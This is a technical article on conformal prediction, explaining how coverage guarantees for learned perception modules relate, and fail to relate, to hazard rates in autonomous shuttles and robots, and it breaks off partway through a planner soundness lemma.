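# From prediction-set coverage of a component to a claim about system hazards

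## Prediction sets, hazards and the steps between them

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of candidate answers that contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses. The set may be a list of labels, an interval of numbers or a region on a map. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022) traces the name and the core theory to the 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer. The method works with any model, including a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands, and it assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution. Engineers who build vehicles and robots around such networks have adopted it for both reasons.

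The people responsible for a vehicle's safety need to know how often the whole vehicle gets into a dangerous state. A pedestrian detector whose prediction sets contain the pedestrian 95% of the time affects this rate, but its coverage alone doesn't determine it. Inferring the rate from the coverage takes several steps, each with its own assumptions.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, the most common version of the method, holds some data out of the model's training. The steps below follow *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021), applied to a detector that estimates a pedestrian's position from a camera image.

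1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that grows as the candidate answer y fits the model's output for the input x less well. For the detector, the distance in metres between the estimated position and the candidate position will do.
2. Collect a calibration set of n cases with known true answers, and compute the score of each true answer.
3. Sort the n scores and take the one of rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where α is the permitted probability of a miss and the brackets mean rounding up. This value, q̂, is the calibration quantile.
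4. For each new input, output every candidate whose score is at most q̂.

The detector's prediction set is then a disc of radius q̂ around the estimated position. With n = 999 and α = 0.05, the rank is 950. If the 950th smallest error in the calibration set was 0.8 metres, the detector reports a disc of radius 0.8 metres from then on.

The method guarantees that the true answer lies in the set with probability at least 1 − α. If no two scores tie, this probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1), so the method is not overly conservative. A miscoverage, or miss, occurs when the true answer lies outside the set.

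The proof combines the score of the new case's true answer with the n calibration scores, giving n + 1 scores. If these are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, then, ties aside, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks. The probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score is therefore k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α when k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The true answer belongs to the set exactly when its score is at most q̂, so this probability is the coverage. The argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor detector makes large errors, which raise q̂ and enlarge the disc. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores consisting of random noise give valid sets, though useless ones.

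The rank in step 3 must not exceed n, because there are only n calibration scores. This requires (n+1)(1−α) ≤ n, or equivalently n ≥ 1/α − 1. With fewer cases, the convention is to set q̂ to infinity, so the prediction set contains every possible answer. However accurate the model is, a bounded set needs at least 19 calibration cases for α = 0.05, 999 for α = 0.001, and 999,999 for one miss in a million.

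Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, although each card dealt changes the odds for the next. The assumption still fails easily in engineering practice. Sun notes that real time series are often not exchangeable, because conditions drift. Video frames from one street scene resemble each other far more than they resemble frames from another, so a thousand frames from twenty scenes are not a thousand exchangeable cases. The guarantee also lapses when the calibration scores influence the choice of score function. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) includes an exercise in which a user makes this mistake by calibrating two models and keeping the one with the smaller error on the calibration data.

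### Average coverage and the coverage of one predictor

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is a probability averaged over both the new input and the random draw of the calibration data. Coverage can therefore be below the guaranteed level for some inputs or some calibration sets.

Coverage is an average over inputs, so the misses can be concentrated in one kind of situation. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. If the sets always cover in group A and never in group B, coverage is 90%. Similarly, a detector that misses every pedestrian in heavy rain after dark, and no others, has 95% coverage if 5% of its inputs come from such nights. Calibrating separately for each group fixes this for groups that the engineers know about and can recognise from the input. No method can guarantee coverage for every input without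 further assumptions.

The marginal coverage guarantee averages over calibration data, which matters because a manufacturer calibrates once and ships the result. The coverage of that one predictor, given its calibration data, is its calibration-conditional coverage. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this quantity, while the lower tail of its distribution determines how often an unlucky calibration set gives low coverage.

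For i.i.d. data with continuous scores the whole distribution is known, a result due to Vovk. Replace each score by its percentile in the true score distribution. The percentiles are uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the coverage of the predictor is the percentile of q̂, in other words the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers. That quantity follows a Beta distribution, Beta(n+1−l, l), where l = ⌊(n+1)α⌋ and the brackets mean rounding down. When (n+1)α is a whole number, the mean is 1 − α and the variance α(1−α)/(n+2), so the spread shrinks only with the square root of n. Working the formula out for α = 0.05 gives these chances of an unlucky calibration:

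| Calibration cases n | Distribution of coverage | Chance that the predictor misses more than 5% | Chance that it misses more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Beta(19, 1) | 38% | 14% |
| 99 | Beta(95, 5) | 44% | 2.5% |
| 999 | Beta(950, 50) | 48% | below one in a million |

More calibration data does not make the shipped predictor more likely to meet its coverage target, but it does reduce the likely shortfall. With 999 cases, the odds of meeting the target are close to even. For α = 0.1 and n = 1000, *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) puts about 96% of the coverage distribution between 0.88 and 0.92, and Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly a thousand calibration cases on the same grounds. In control engineering, *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the Beta distribution to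 choose the calibration size for reachable sets, the regions a controlled system can reach.

A user who wants assurance about the one predictor they have can calibrate more strictly. Angelopoulos and colleagues run the recipe at a smaller level α′, chosen so that, under the Beta distribution, true coverage falls below 1 − α with a probability of only δ. With n = 999, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, α′ is 0.039, and the threshold is the 961st smallest score instead of the 950th. The adjustment is modest, but it requires i.i.d. data, because exchangeability alone does not guarantee that the empirical quantile of the calibration scores will be close to the true quantile.

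This assurance holds for split conformal prediction but not, in general, for full conformal prediction, which refits the model for every candidate answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a contrived score for which the realised coverage in large samples is zero with probability nearly α. At α = 0.05, about one calibration in twenty would then produce a predictor that always misses, even though the average coverage across calibrations would still be 95%.

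Checking a predictor in the field adds further scatter because the check uses a finite number of new cases. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) derives the exact distribution of the coverage observed in such a batch, which depends only on the batch size, α and n. With 999 calibration cases and 100 new ones, the standard deviation is about 2.3 percentage points at a target of 95%, so an observed coverage of 93% is no sign of a fault.

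Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem in robotics in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*. They wanted networks that use a robot's camera images to raise an alarm before the robot fails. On a one-dimensional toy problem, they compared the error of conformal predictors with a guaranteed error of 0.05. The average error over many training sets met the guarantee, but the predictors varied so widely that many had errors above 0.05, as expected from the Beta distribution.

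Their own method rests on PAC-Bayes theory, short for "probably approximately correct". It bounds the expected error of a predictor drawn at random from a learned distribution P by the training error plus

√[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ],

where N is the number of training environments and KL(P‖P₀) measures how far learning has moved P away from a distribution P₀ fixed beforehand. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, so the user can make bad draws as rare as desired. It costs data, since the margin shrinks like 1/√N, against 1/N for the conformal average. For a drone flying among obstacles, Farid and colleagues used 20,000 simulated environments and obtained a bound of 12.8% on wrong predictions, compared with 10.1% in simulation and one wrong prediction in 15 real flights. They did not run conformal predictors on the drone. They also regard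 it as non-trivial to reduce the share of bad conformal predictors, which seems too pessimistic for the split version with i.i.d. data, where the stricter level α′ does exactly that.

### From coverage to hazards

In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. For example, a driver who can no longer stop before hitting a pedestrian has created a hazard, even if the pedestrian jumps clear. The hazard rate here is the expected number of hazards per hour of operation. In survival analysis, "hazard rate" instead means the instantaneous failure rate of an item that has lasted until now. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A typical claim in a safety case is that the hazard rate is below a given limit.

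An automated shuttle approaching a pedestrian crossing might have three learned modules. A detector outputs a region for the pedestrian's present position, a trajectory predictor outputs one for the pedestrian's position a short time ahead, and a localiser outputs one for the shuttle's own position. Each module makes two predictions a second and an approach lasts 30 seconds, so one approach has 60 time steps and, across the three modules, 180 module-steps. The hazard is that the shuttle reaches a position and speed from which it can no longer stop before reaching a pedestrian on the crossing.

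Suppose the engineers calibrate every module at α = 0.05, using one randomly chosen time step from each of 999 recorded crossings, so that the calibration cases are exchangeable with a random time step of a new crossing. Each module then misses at most 5% of the time on average, or three times in a 60-step crossing. The three modules together therefore miss at most nine times per crossing on average. This holds even if the misses are not independent, because expected values always add. With continuous scores and n = 999, the proof gives a coverage of exactly 950/1000, so the expected number of misses is exactly nine.

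Nine misses per crossing would be an absurd hazard count, and most of them will indeed be harmless. The true position may lie a few centimetres outside the detector's disc, or the trajectory predictor may miss a pedestrian who turns back to the kerb. A hazard can also arise without any miss, for instance when the planner brakes too late or the brakes fail. The two kinds of statement differ in every part:

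| | Coverage statement | Hazard statement |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The true value lies outside one module's set | The whole shuttle is in a dangerous state |
| Unit | One prediction | One hour of operation |
| Population | Inputs exchangeable with the calibration cases | Everything the shuttle meets in service, including situations its own driving brings about |
| Kind of probability | An average over new inputs and calibration draws | An expected count per hour for the shuttle actually deployed |

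Systems whose components have the same nominal coverage can differ widely in safety. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) simulated a car that had to overtake one vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. Its basic controller ignored both vehicles, and a learned safety filter took over when the car was close to danger. The filter used a neural network's estimate of how close the car would come to a collision or the road's edge if it started evasive action. Tabbara and colleagues trained five such networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, and calibrated each to the same nominal coverage on 10,000 states at α = 0.06. In 50 runs per network, the share of runs with a collision or a departure from the road ranged from 2% to 22%, compared with 46% without a filter. The worst network also had the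 widest safety margin. Tabbara and colleagues think its filter probably intervened too early and carried the car into states that were rare in the training data. Fifty runs per network is a small sample. They also concede that the calibration states came from a different switching rule than the one used in the runs, so actual coverage may also have fallen. The experiment cannot separate the effect of early intervention from that of lower coverage.

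Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, show mathematically that a coverage guarantee can hold even if unsafe runs are common. When the score records only whether a run of the system ended safe or unsafe, the conformal set for the next run is either {safe} or {safe, unsafe}. The larger set always contains the true outcome but is uninformative, and the method can meet the guarantee simply by outputting it often enough. They list three papers from 2024, by Chilakamarri and colleagues, Lin and Bansal, and Vincent and colleagues, that in their view mistake such a guarantee for a safety certificate. They recommend binomial confidence intervals, which estimate the probability of an unsafe run directly from the number of unsafe runs observed.

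Their criticism is right about what coverage means, but the conformal calculation still has some use. Suppose an engineer fixes all levels in advance and claims "at most a fraction E of runs are unsafe" only when the prediction set is {safe}. The theorem that Coppola and Mazo discuss then limits the chance of a false claim to δ. This tests the unsafe fraction against a single threshold, E, but does not estimate the fraction itself.

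A safety case for the shuttle that starts from the modules' coverage requires five inferences. First, the sets must cover the right target, because a region for the pedestrian's current position is little help to a planner that needs the position two seconds from now. Second, the downstream logic (the planner, controller or rule that receives the sets) must pick an action that is safe for every candidate in the set. Third, the argument must sum misses over time steps and modules. The simplest tool, the union bound, caps the probability of at least one miss at the sum of the separate probabilities, but here that sum is nine, which excludes nothing because no probability exceeds one. Fourth, the argument must account for dependence between misses, since fog that obscures the detector's view for ten seconds produces twenty misses in one crossing, while many other crossings have none. Fifth,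 converting a probability per crossing into a hazard rate requires establishing how many crossings the shuttle makes in an hour and what can go wrong between them.

Engineers can avoid most of this by calibrating on failures of the whole system. They run the complete shuttle through many crossings, record for each one whether a hazard occurred or how narrowly the shuttle avoided it, and bound the probability of a hazard in the next crossing. Farid and colleagues take a single error value from each run in this way. Successive camera frames within a run depend on each other, but runs in independently drawn environments are i.i.d. Tabbara and colleagues add a similar check over whole trajectories as a second stage, because they could not tell from the coverage of single states whether the car was safe. Conformal risk control, which bounds the expected value of a chosen loss, extends the approach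 to outcomes that vary in severity. The drawback of calibrating on whole crossings is that a crossing with 180 predictions becomes one data point. The condition n ≥ 1/α − 1 then applies to crossings, so a conformal bound of one hazard in a thousand crossings requires at least 999 recorded crossings.

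## What the prediction set is calibrated to cover

A conformal guarantee concerns a single event, that the true answer scores no more than the calibration quantile q̂. The engineer defines this event by choosing the score, the calibration cases and the labels that count as true. The proof holds for every such choice, so a guarantee can be valid and still concern the wrong event. The shuttle's planner needs the position of every pedestrian near the crossing, and work on object detection shows that a 95% guarantee can fall far short of that.

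### Boxes around detected objects

For each camera image, an object detector outputs a list of rectangles, or bounding boxes, each with a confidence score and a probability for every object class. The network first generates far more boxes than there are objects. Non-maximum suppression removes near-duplicates, and a threshold then discards boxes with low confidence scores.

The obvious conformal correction is to add a margin to the remaining boxes. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) did this for images taken from a train driver's viewpoint, enlarging the height and width of the boxes to reach a chosen probability of success. To calibrate the margin, the engineer pairs each true box with a predicted one and measures how far the true box extends beyond the predicted one. A pedestrian the detector missed has no predicted box.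 If the engineer leaves such cases out, the guarantee applies only to objects the detector found.

If the shuttle's detector finds 900 of 1,000 pedestrians and the enlarged boxes contain 95% of those 900, then 855 pedestrians are inside a box and 145 are not. The miss rate is 14.5%, although the nominal α is 5%. The gap can be much larger. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) used groups of four networks to detect cars in laser-scanner point clouds, and reported a car only when at least three of the four found it. The reported detections matched 86% of the annotated cars in KITTI and 40% of those in nuScenes, two public driving datasets. The nuScenes networks had only about half the usual training, and the count includes cars at any distance, so the 40% does not show what good detectors achieve. But a margin calibrated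 on those detections would not have accounted for the other 60% of the annotated cars.

In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) call this the "true-positive limit" of an earlier method by de Grancey and colleagues. One way around it is to match every true object to the nearest predicted box, even if that box already belongs to another object. A missed pedestrian then counts as an error unless the margin around a neighbour's box is wide enough to cover both people. A box that wide would indicate to the planner that somebody is in the area, but not how many people.

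A guarantee that counts every object can still be per object or per image. At α = 0.05, a per-object guarantee means that 95% of true boxes lie inside their predicted boxes, while a per-image guarantee can require that, in 95% of images, every true box does. With ten pedestrians in every image and independent misses, a 5% miss rate per pedestrian leaves at least one person uncovered in about 40% of images (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Andéol and colleagues prefer the per-image form because the per-object form implicitly assumes that objects in the same image are independent.

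A per-image average can also hide a severe failure. Suppose that 19 images show one pedestrian each and a twentieth shows a crowd of 20. If the detector covers the 19 single pedestrians but misses the whole crowd, the average share of uncovered pedestrians per image is only 5%, even though the detector missed 20 of the 39 pedestrians.

The direction of an error matters too. The shuttle's detector uses the distance between the estimated and true positions as its score, so a pedestrian two metres nearer than estimated scores the same as one two metres farther away, although only the nearer one leaves the shuttle less room to brake. The symmetric guarantee still limits dangerous errors to 5%, because they are a subset of all errors. But harmless errors also affect the radius, and the guarantee doesn't determine how the 5% divides between the two directions. If the planner only needs a lower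 limit on the pedestrian's distance, a better score is the estimated distance minus the true distance. Underestimates of distance then no longer widen the margin, and all of α is available for overestimates, which are the dangerous errors.

Andéol and colleagues use a one-sided score for boxes. If the predicted box has left, top, right and bottom edges (l̂, t̂, r̂, b̂) in pixels, measured from the top left of the image, and the true box has (l, t, r, b), the score is

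max{ l̂ − l, t̂ − t, r − r̂, b − b̂ }.

The score is the smallest margin that, added to every side of the predicted box, makes it contain the true one. For a prediction of (100, 50, 140, 150) and a true box of (104, 47, 143, 149), the true box extends past the predicted one by −4, 3, 3 and −1 pixels on the left, top, right and bottom, so the score is 3 pixels. Predicting too large a box doesn't raise the score. The score suits a requirement that the box contain the whole object, but a box in pixels doesn't give the planner a distance in metres.

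### Sequential conformal risk control

In the same paper, Andéol and colleagues propose sequential conformal risk control, which covers the whole detector, including the confidence threshold that sets how many boxes the detector keeps. It builds on conformal risk control, which picks the smallest setting for which the average of the calibration losses and one worst-case loss for the unseen image is at most α.

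The method calibrates the confidence threshold first. It then calibrates the margin around the boxes and the cut-off that determines which classes go into each object's label set, each separately. Each step has its own loss, computed per image. The table gives the main choices and the best results for the DETR detector on the MS-COCO photo collection, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing.

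| Step | Loss on one image | Average set size | Measured loss (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 if there are fewer boxes than objects, else 0 | 26.4 boxes per image | 0.019 (0.02) |
| Confidence | Shortfall of boxes, as a share of the objects | 18.9 boxes per image | 0.018 (0.02) |
| Localisation | 1 if too few objects lie wholly inside their boxes, else 0 | Boxes stretched 1.63 times | 0.045 (0.05) |
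| Localisation | Share of objects not wholly inside their boxes | Boxes stretched 1.58 times | 0.049 (0.05) |
| Localisation | Average share of an object's area outside its box | Boxes stretched 1.06 times | 0.051 (0.05) |
| Classification | Share of objects whose class is not in the label set | 1.04 classes per object | 0.051 (0.05) |

Using the same calibration images for both steps means that the second-step losses on those images and on a new image are no longer exchangeable. This is because the margin depends on which boxes pass the threshold, and the threshold depends on the calibration images but not on the new one. Andéol and colleagues therefore compute two thresholds. The detector operates with the cautious one, which is computed by assuming the worst possible loss on the new image and keeps more boxes. They use the optimistic one, computed by assuming no loss on the new image,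 only to calibrate the margin and the label sets. It keeps fewer boxes.

The proof uses a hypothetical third threshold, computed with the new image's actual loss. This threshold lies between the other two and depends on all n + 1 images symmetrically, so the exchangeability argument applies to it. Calibrating with fewer boxes than this threshold would keep can only widen the margin, and operating with more boxes can only reduce the loss. Both statements assume that an extra box never increases the loss, but in practice it sometimes does, because a new box can change which prediction a true object is matched to. Andéol and colleagues fix this by replacing each loss with a slightly larger one that never rises as boxes are added, which makes the prediction sets larger.

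The larger of the localisation and classification losses on an image never exceeds their sum, so its expected value is at most α_loc + α_cls, which is the total α. In the experiment above, the levels of 0.05 and 0.05 gave a joint level of 0.10. The confidence level of 0.02 does not enter this sum, but it must be lower than each of the other two by at least 1/(n+1) so that the second step always has a feasible setting. Including the box count in the joint guarantee would raise the total to 0.12 and require the detector to propose enough boxes. The engineer must fix the split before looking at the calibration data.

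The measured losses were at or very close to their targets, as the theorem predicts. The joint loss ranged from 0.083 to 0.100 against the limit of 0.10, so the addition was sometimes stricter than necessary. Andéol and colleagues admit that calibrating on the MS-COCO validation images may violate the assumptions, since developers also use these images to select models.

No single configuration achieved all the set sizes in the table, so they look more practical than they are. The sizes depend heavily on how the method matches true objects to predicted boxes. Matching by position alone kept the boxes tight, with a stretch of 1.06, but the label sets held 44 classes on average because the nearest box often had the wrong class. Matching by class reduced the label sets to about one class but stretched the boxes by a factor of 15. A weighted mixture of the two gave a stretch of 1.40 and nearly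 nine classes per object. An engineer who wants both guarantees together should expect similar figures.

The choice of loss also changes what the guarantee means for a pedestrian. The area-based loss comes from the group's railway work, including *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), and gives by far the smallest margins. But an average uncovered area of 5% can mean that every pedestrian has a foot outside the box or that one pedestrian in twenty is entirely outside it. Andéol and colleagues accept that some critical applications need the whole object inside the box. The two confidence losses compare the number of boxes and ignore their positions, so a box around a lamp-post makes up for a missing box around a pedestrian, and the error appears only in the localisation step.

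The method also does not limit false detections. The share of reported boxes that are correct can rise or fall as the threshold changes, so the calibration rule does not work for it. In one test image, the detector mistook the moon for a kite, an error the guarantee allows.

Patel and Jung bounded the opposite error, the share of wrong detections among those accepted, averaged over frames (single sweeps of the laser scanner). They set the acceptance threshold with learn then test, which accepts a setting only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that its risk is too high. A frame without accepted detections counts as error-free, so a detector can meet a limit on this error by rejecting nearly everything. Thresholds that still met a 1% limit when carried over to new conditions let through at most 29% of the correct detections. Patel and Jung conclude that a safety argument needs a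 second target for missed objects, which may be the more hazardous error.

### Wrong and disputed labels

The "true" answers in the calibration set are labels produced by a person or a process, and they can be wrong. Random labelling mistakes are the most benign kind of error. Suppose α = 0.05, so that 5% of calibration scores may exceed q̂, and suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and all of these score above q̂. Correct labels then account for only the remaining two percentage points, so the sets miss about 2% of correct labels (2 out of 97). According to *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023), Einbinder and colleagues established in *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) that standard sets are conservative under certain forms of random error, often excessively so, but offered no way to reduce the excess or to guard against other forms.

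Einbinder and colleagues left open whether conformal risk control, the case relevant to the detection method above, is equally robust to label noise. The effect of label noise is also not always benign. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a coverage gap caused by uniform label noise in online conformal prediction, which adjusts the threshold after each new label.

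Corrections exist, but they usually require knowing how noisy the labels are. The online method assumes a known noise rate. *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise* (Penso and Goldberger, 2024) estimates the noise-free score from the noisy labels and the noise level, and reports much smaller sets on medical images at the required coverage. For the shuttle, finding the noise level would require relabelling a sample of crossings more carefully.

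Andéol and colleagues found that inconsistent labels appear as detector failures even when the detector is right. In MS-COCO, for example, annotators sometimes drew a box around each book on a shelf and sometimes one box around the whole row, and they labelled a statue as a person. At low α, the margins must grow until the sets cover these cases too, which can make the sets useless.

Annotators will differ on whether a person at the kerb intends to cross, because it is a matter of judgement. Treating the majority vote as the truth erases this disagreement and makes the calibration scores too low. Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, tested this on the classification of skin conditions and found that calibration on voted labels undercovered the experts' own labels by 10%. Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws several labels at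 random for each calibration case in proportion to the experts' opinions. If three of ten experts think a pedestrian is about to cross, about 30% of the draws for that case are "crossing".

The resulting sets cover the distribution of expert opinion, which may differ from the truth. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) argues that nothing better is available, because labels nearly always come from annotation and even physical measurements contain errors. This seems right for intentions, but it is too pessimistic for a pedestrian's position, because a survey-grade instrument can measure that with an error far smaller than the shuttle's braking distance.

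### Misses in the dangerous scenes

Even with the right event and perfect labels, coverage averages over all scenes, and most scenes are harmless. Suppose that 1% of scenes are dangerous, in the sense that a miss there would lead to a hazard. With α = 0.05, the detector may miss in 5% of all scenes. It could miss in every dangerous scene and in about 4% of the others, and still keep its guarantee. In general, if a fraction p of scenes is dangerous, marginal coverage gives

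P(miss | dangerous) ≤ α / p,

which excludes nothing once α is as large as p. Dangerous scenes are often the difficult ones, with poor light, partly hidden pedestrians or sudden movements, so concentrated misses are a realistic prospect.

A smaller α helps in principle. To keep the miss rate in dangerous scenes to 5%, the engineer would need α = 0.0005. That requires at least 1,999 calibration scenes, of which about 20 would be dangerous. With exactly 1,999 scenes, q̂ is the largest score, so one unusually large error in a harmless scene can enlarge every later prediction set.

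Class-conditional calibration reaches the same 5% more directly. The engineer computes q̂ from the scores of the dangerous scenes alone. This requires at least 19 dangerous scenes, almost the same number as before, but harmless scenes no longer affect the result, and the engineer can collect dangerous ones on purpose. If the shuttle cannot detect which scenes are dangerous while driving, it can apply the larger margin everywhere. The same method protects coverage for rare classes of object, such as pedestrians among cars.

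### A warning system calibrated on unsafe cases

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used this idea to tune a driver-warning system. A model forecasts how the traffic will move, and a score g condenses the forecast into one number, such as the predicted distance to the nearest vehicle. The true future has a safety score f of the same kind, and a situation is unsafe if f falls below a threshold f₀. The requirement is a limit on the false-negative rate, the share of unsafe situations without a warning:

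P(no warning | f < f₀) ≤ ε*.

Luo and colleagues keep only the M situations in past data that turned out unsafe. For a new forecast, the system counts how many of these had a lower value of g, adds one and divides by M + 1. It warns if the result is at most 1 − ε, which means it warns unless the forecast looks safer than nearly all of the M situations. The calculation doesn't require knowing whether the present situation is unsafe, because it always compares the forecast with past unsafe situations.

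The usual rank argument, restricted to unsafe cases, shows that the false-negative rate is at most ε + 1/(M+1), where M is the number of unsafe cases. For a target rate of ε*, the engineer sets ε = ε* − 1/(M+1). This is positive only if M exceeds 1/ε* − 1, which is 19 for a target of 5%. Luo and colleagues found that about 1.5 times that number was enough in practice.

The tests used recorded drives from nuScenes and from a larger Lyft dataset, with one trajectory per scene to keep the cases exchangeable. Results were averaged over 100 random splits of the data. With only 50 to 70 unsafe examples from nuScenes, the false-negative rate stayed within the bound, and false alarms occurred in well under 1% of safe situations. On simulated robot grasps, where "unsafe" meant that the robot would fail to pick up the object, a target of 5% gave a false-negative rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of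 11%. When random noise replaced the score g, the false-negative rate still met its bound, but the system raised the alarm in 90% to 95% of safe cases.

Luo and colleagues prove that, for warning rules that use only the new score's rank among T unsafe examples, even a perfect score cannot prevent constant alarms when T is too small. Such a rule uses the rank with probability γ and otherwise warns regardless of it.

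1. If the rule is ever silent, it is silent for at least one of the T + 1 possible ranks.
2. An unsafe situation lands on that rank with probability 1/(T+1), so the false-negative rate is at least γ/(T+1).
3. Keeping this rate at or below ε therefore requires γ ≤ (T+1)ε.
4. In a safe situation the rule still warns regardless with probability 1 − γ, so the false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (T+1)ε.

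If a manufacturer has 50 recordings of unsafe situations and wants to miss at most one unsafe situation in a thousand, it must accept false alarms in about 95% of safe situations. Luo and colleagues prove this limit only for this class of warning rules, but they conjecture that it holds for all warning rules.

Because the calibration uses only unsafe cases, the guarantee still holds if unsafe situations become more or less frequent. Engineers can therefore collect unsafe cases at a higher rate than they occur in service. The collected cases must still resemble the unsafe situations that occur in service, and near misses staged on a test track may not.

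The definition of "unsafe" needs the same scrutiny as the score. In the driving experiments, it meant that another road user came within a certain distance, weighted so that those ahead counted as closer than those to the side. Recorded traffic contains many such moments that endanger nobody. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) instead defines failure by the behaviour of the whole system. The study simulated a light aircraft taxiing along a runway, steered by a neural network that estimates its position from camera images, and computed the starting states from which the aircraft would leave the runway. Images from those states count as failures, even where the network's error is small. A classifier trained on these images triggers a fallback controller, and a conformal guarantee covers the classifier's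 recall (the share of failure images it flags). The classifier outperformed detectors based on the network's prediction error or uncertainty. However, the computed boundary between safe and failing states is a neural-network approximation, so any error in it carries over into the labels that the guarantee depends on.

### The price in dangerous cases

Luo and colleagues promote the small samples their method needs, but the resulting guarantee covers the false-negative rate averaged over calibration sets. With M = 29 unsafe calibration scores and a target of 5%, the system gives no warning only when the new score is above all 29, so its average false-negative rate is 1/30, or 3.3%. For i.i.d. data with continuous scores, the one system actually shipped has a 23% chance (0.95²⁹) of missing more than 5% of unsafe situations, and a nearly 5% chance of missing more than 10%. Luo and colleagues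 also point out that misses may be correlated, which makes their guarantee more reassuring to an individual driver than to the operator of a large fleet.

They argue that assurance about a single system requires far more data, with the amount growing as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Their calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on averages, which requires about 600 unsafe cases at ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence. This overstates the data needed, because a system that stays silent only above the highest of M unsafe scores misses more than 5% of unsafe situations with probability 0.95^M, which falls below 5% at M = 59. The stronger assurance therefore needs about three times the minimum of 19 cases, although it assumes i.i.d. data and produces more false alarms than a larger sample would.

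Patel and Jung apply the same formula to each driving condition. To show at error probability δ′ that an error rate is at most α, a test needs at least

n ≥ ln δ′ / ln(1 − α)

independent cases, even if none contains an error. At a limit of 1%, this comes to 299 cases for selecting a threshold (δ′ = 0.05) and 368 fresh ones for testing it (δ′ = 0.025). At 0.1%, selection alone needs 2,995. The numbers apply to every condition that needs its own evidence, such as rain or far distance.

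Public datasets cannot supply enough independent cases. Patel and Jung count each recording as one case, since frames from the same recording depend on each other. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, including 24 in daylight rain. Patel and Jung made 240 comparisons in which they transferred a threshold from one condition to another. Only five gave a definite result when recordings were the independent cases, all at a loose limit of 10%. Treating frames as independent gave 168 definite results, but their error probability is not guaranteed. On that weaker evidence, a threshold set in clear weather at the 10% limit let the share of wrong detections rise from 9% to 17% in rain, which suggests that separate calibration is worth doing.

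### Errors outside the reach of recalibration

More calibration data does not help if the detector never proposes a box for a pedestrian. Lowering the confidence threshold recovers weak proposals, but it cannot create one if the network did not respond to the pedestrian at all. Sequential conformal risk control assumes at least one proposal per image, and a pedestrian without a box can then be covered only by enlarging another person's box. Recalibration also cannot turn a region for the pedestrian's present position into one for a later position. Predicting a later position requires a different model and different labels.

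Pedestrians who are absent from the labels are the most serious case, because they leave no trace in the calibration. An annotator may overlook a person in dark clothing at night for the same reason that the detector does, and a laser scanner used as the reference may receive no return from someone behind a parked van. Let u be the share of pedestrians missing from the labels. If the detector misses all of them too, its true miss rate can be as high as

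u + (1 − u)α.

With u = 2% and α = 5%, this is 6.9%. Reducing α to 0.1% lowers it only to 2.1%. Once α is below the error rate of the labels, reducing it further has almost no effect.

A detector reveals gaps in the labels when it finds objects that the annotators missed. On KITTI, one of Patel and Jung's thresholds accepted 1,536 detections that were counted as wrong and had no annotation of another class beneath them and hardly any overlap with an annotated car. Some of these may be real cars that nobody had marked, but Patel and Jung did not measure how many. A reviewer can check these 1,536 places, but there is no such list for objects that both the detector and the labels missed. Estimating u therefore requires an independent record of the same scenes, such as a second type of sensor or a fresh search through the raw recordings.

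## How a planner turns prediction sets into safe actions

A prediction set reduces risk only through how the planner acts on it. Even if the shuttle's detector reports a well-calibrated disc around every pedestrian, the shuttle can still hit a pedestrian if its planner uses only the centre of each disc. Every argument from coverage to safety therefore depends on a short lemma about how the planner uses the sets.

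### The soundness lemma

Take one run of the shuttle, such as one approach to the crossing, and suppose that three conditions hold throughout:

1. Every true value lies in its prediction set.
2. At every step, at least one action avoids the hazard for every combination of values in the current sets.
3. The planner always chooses such an action if there is one.

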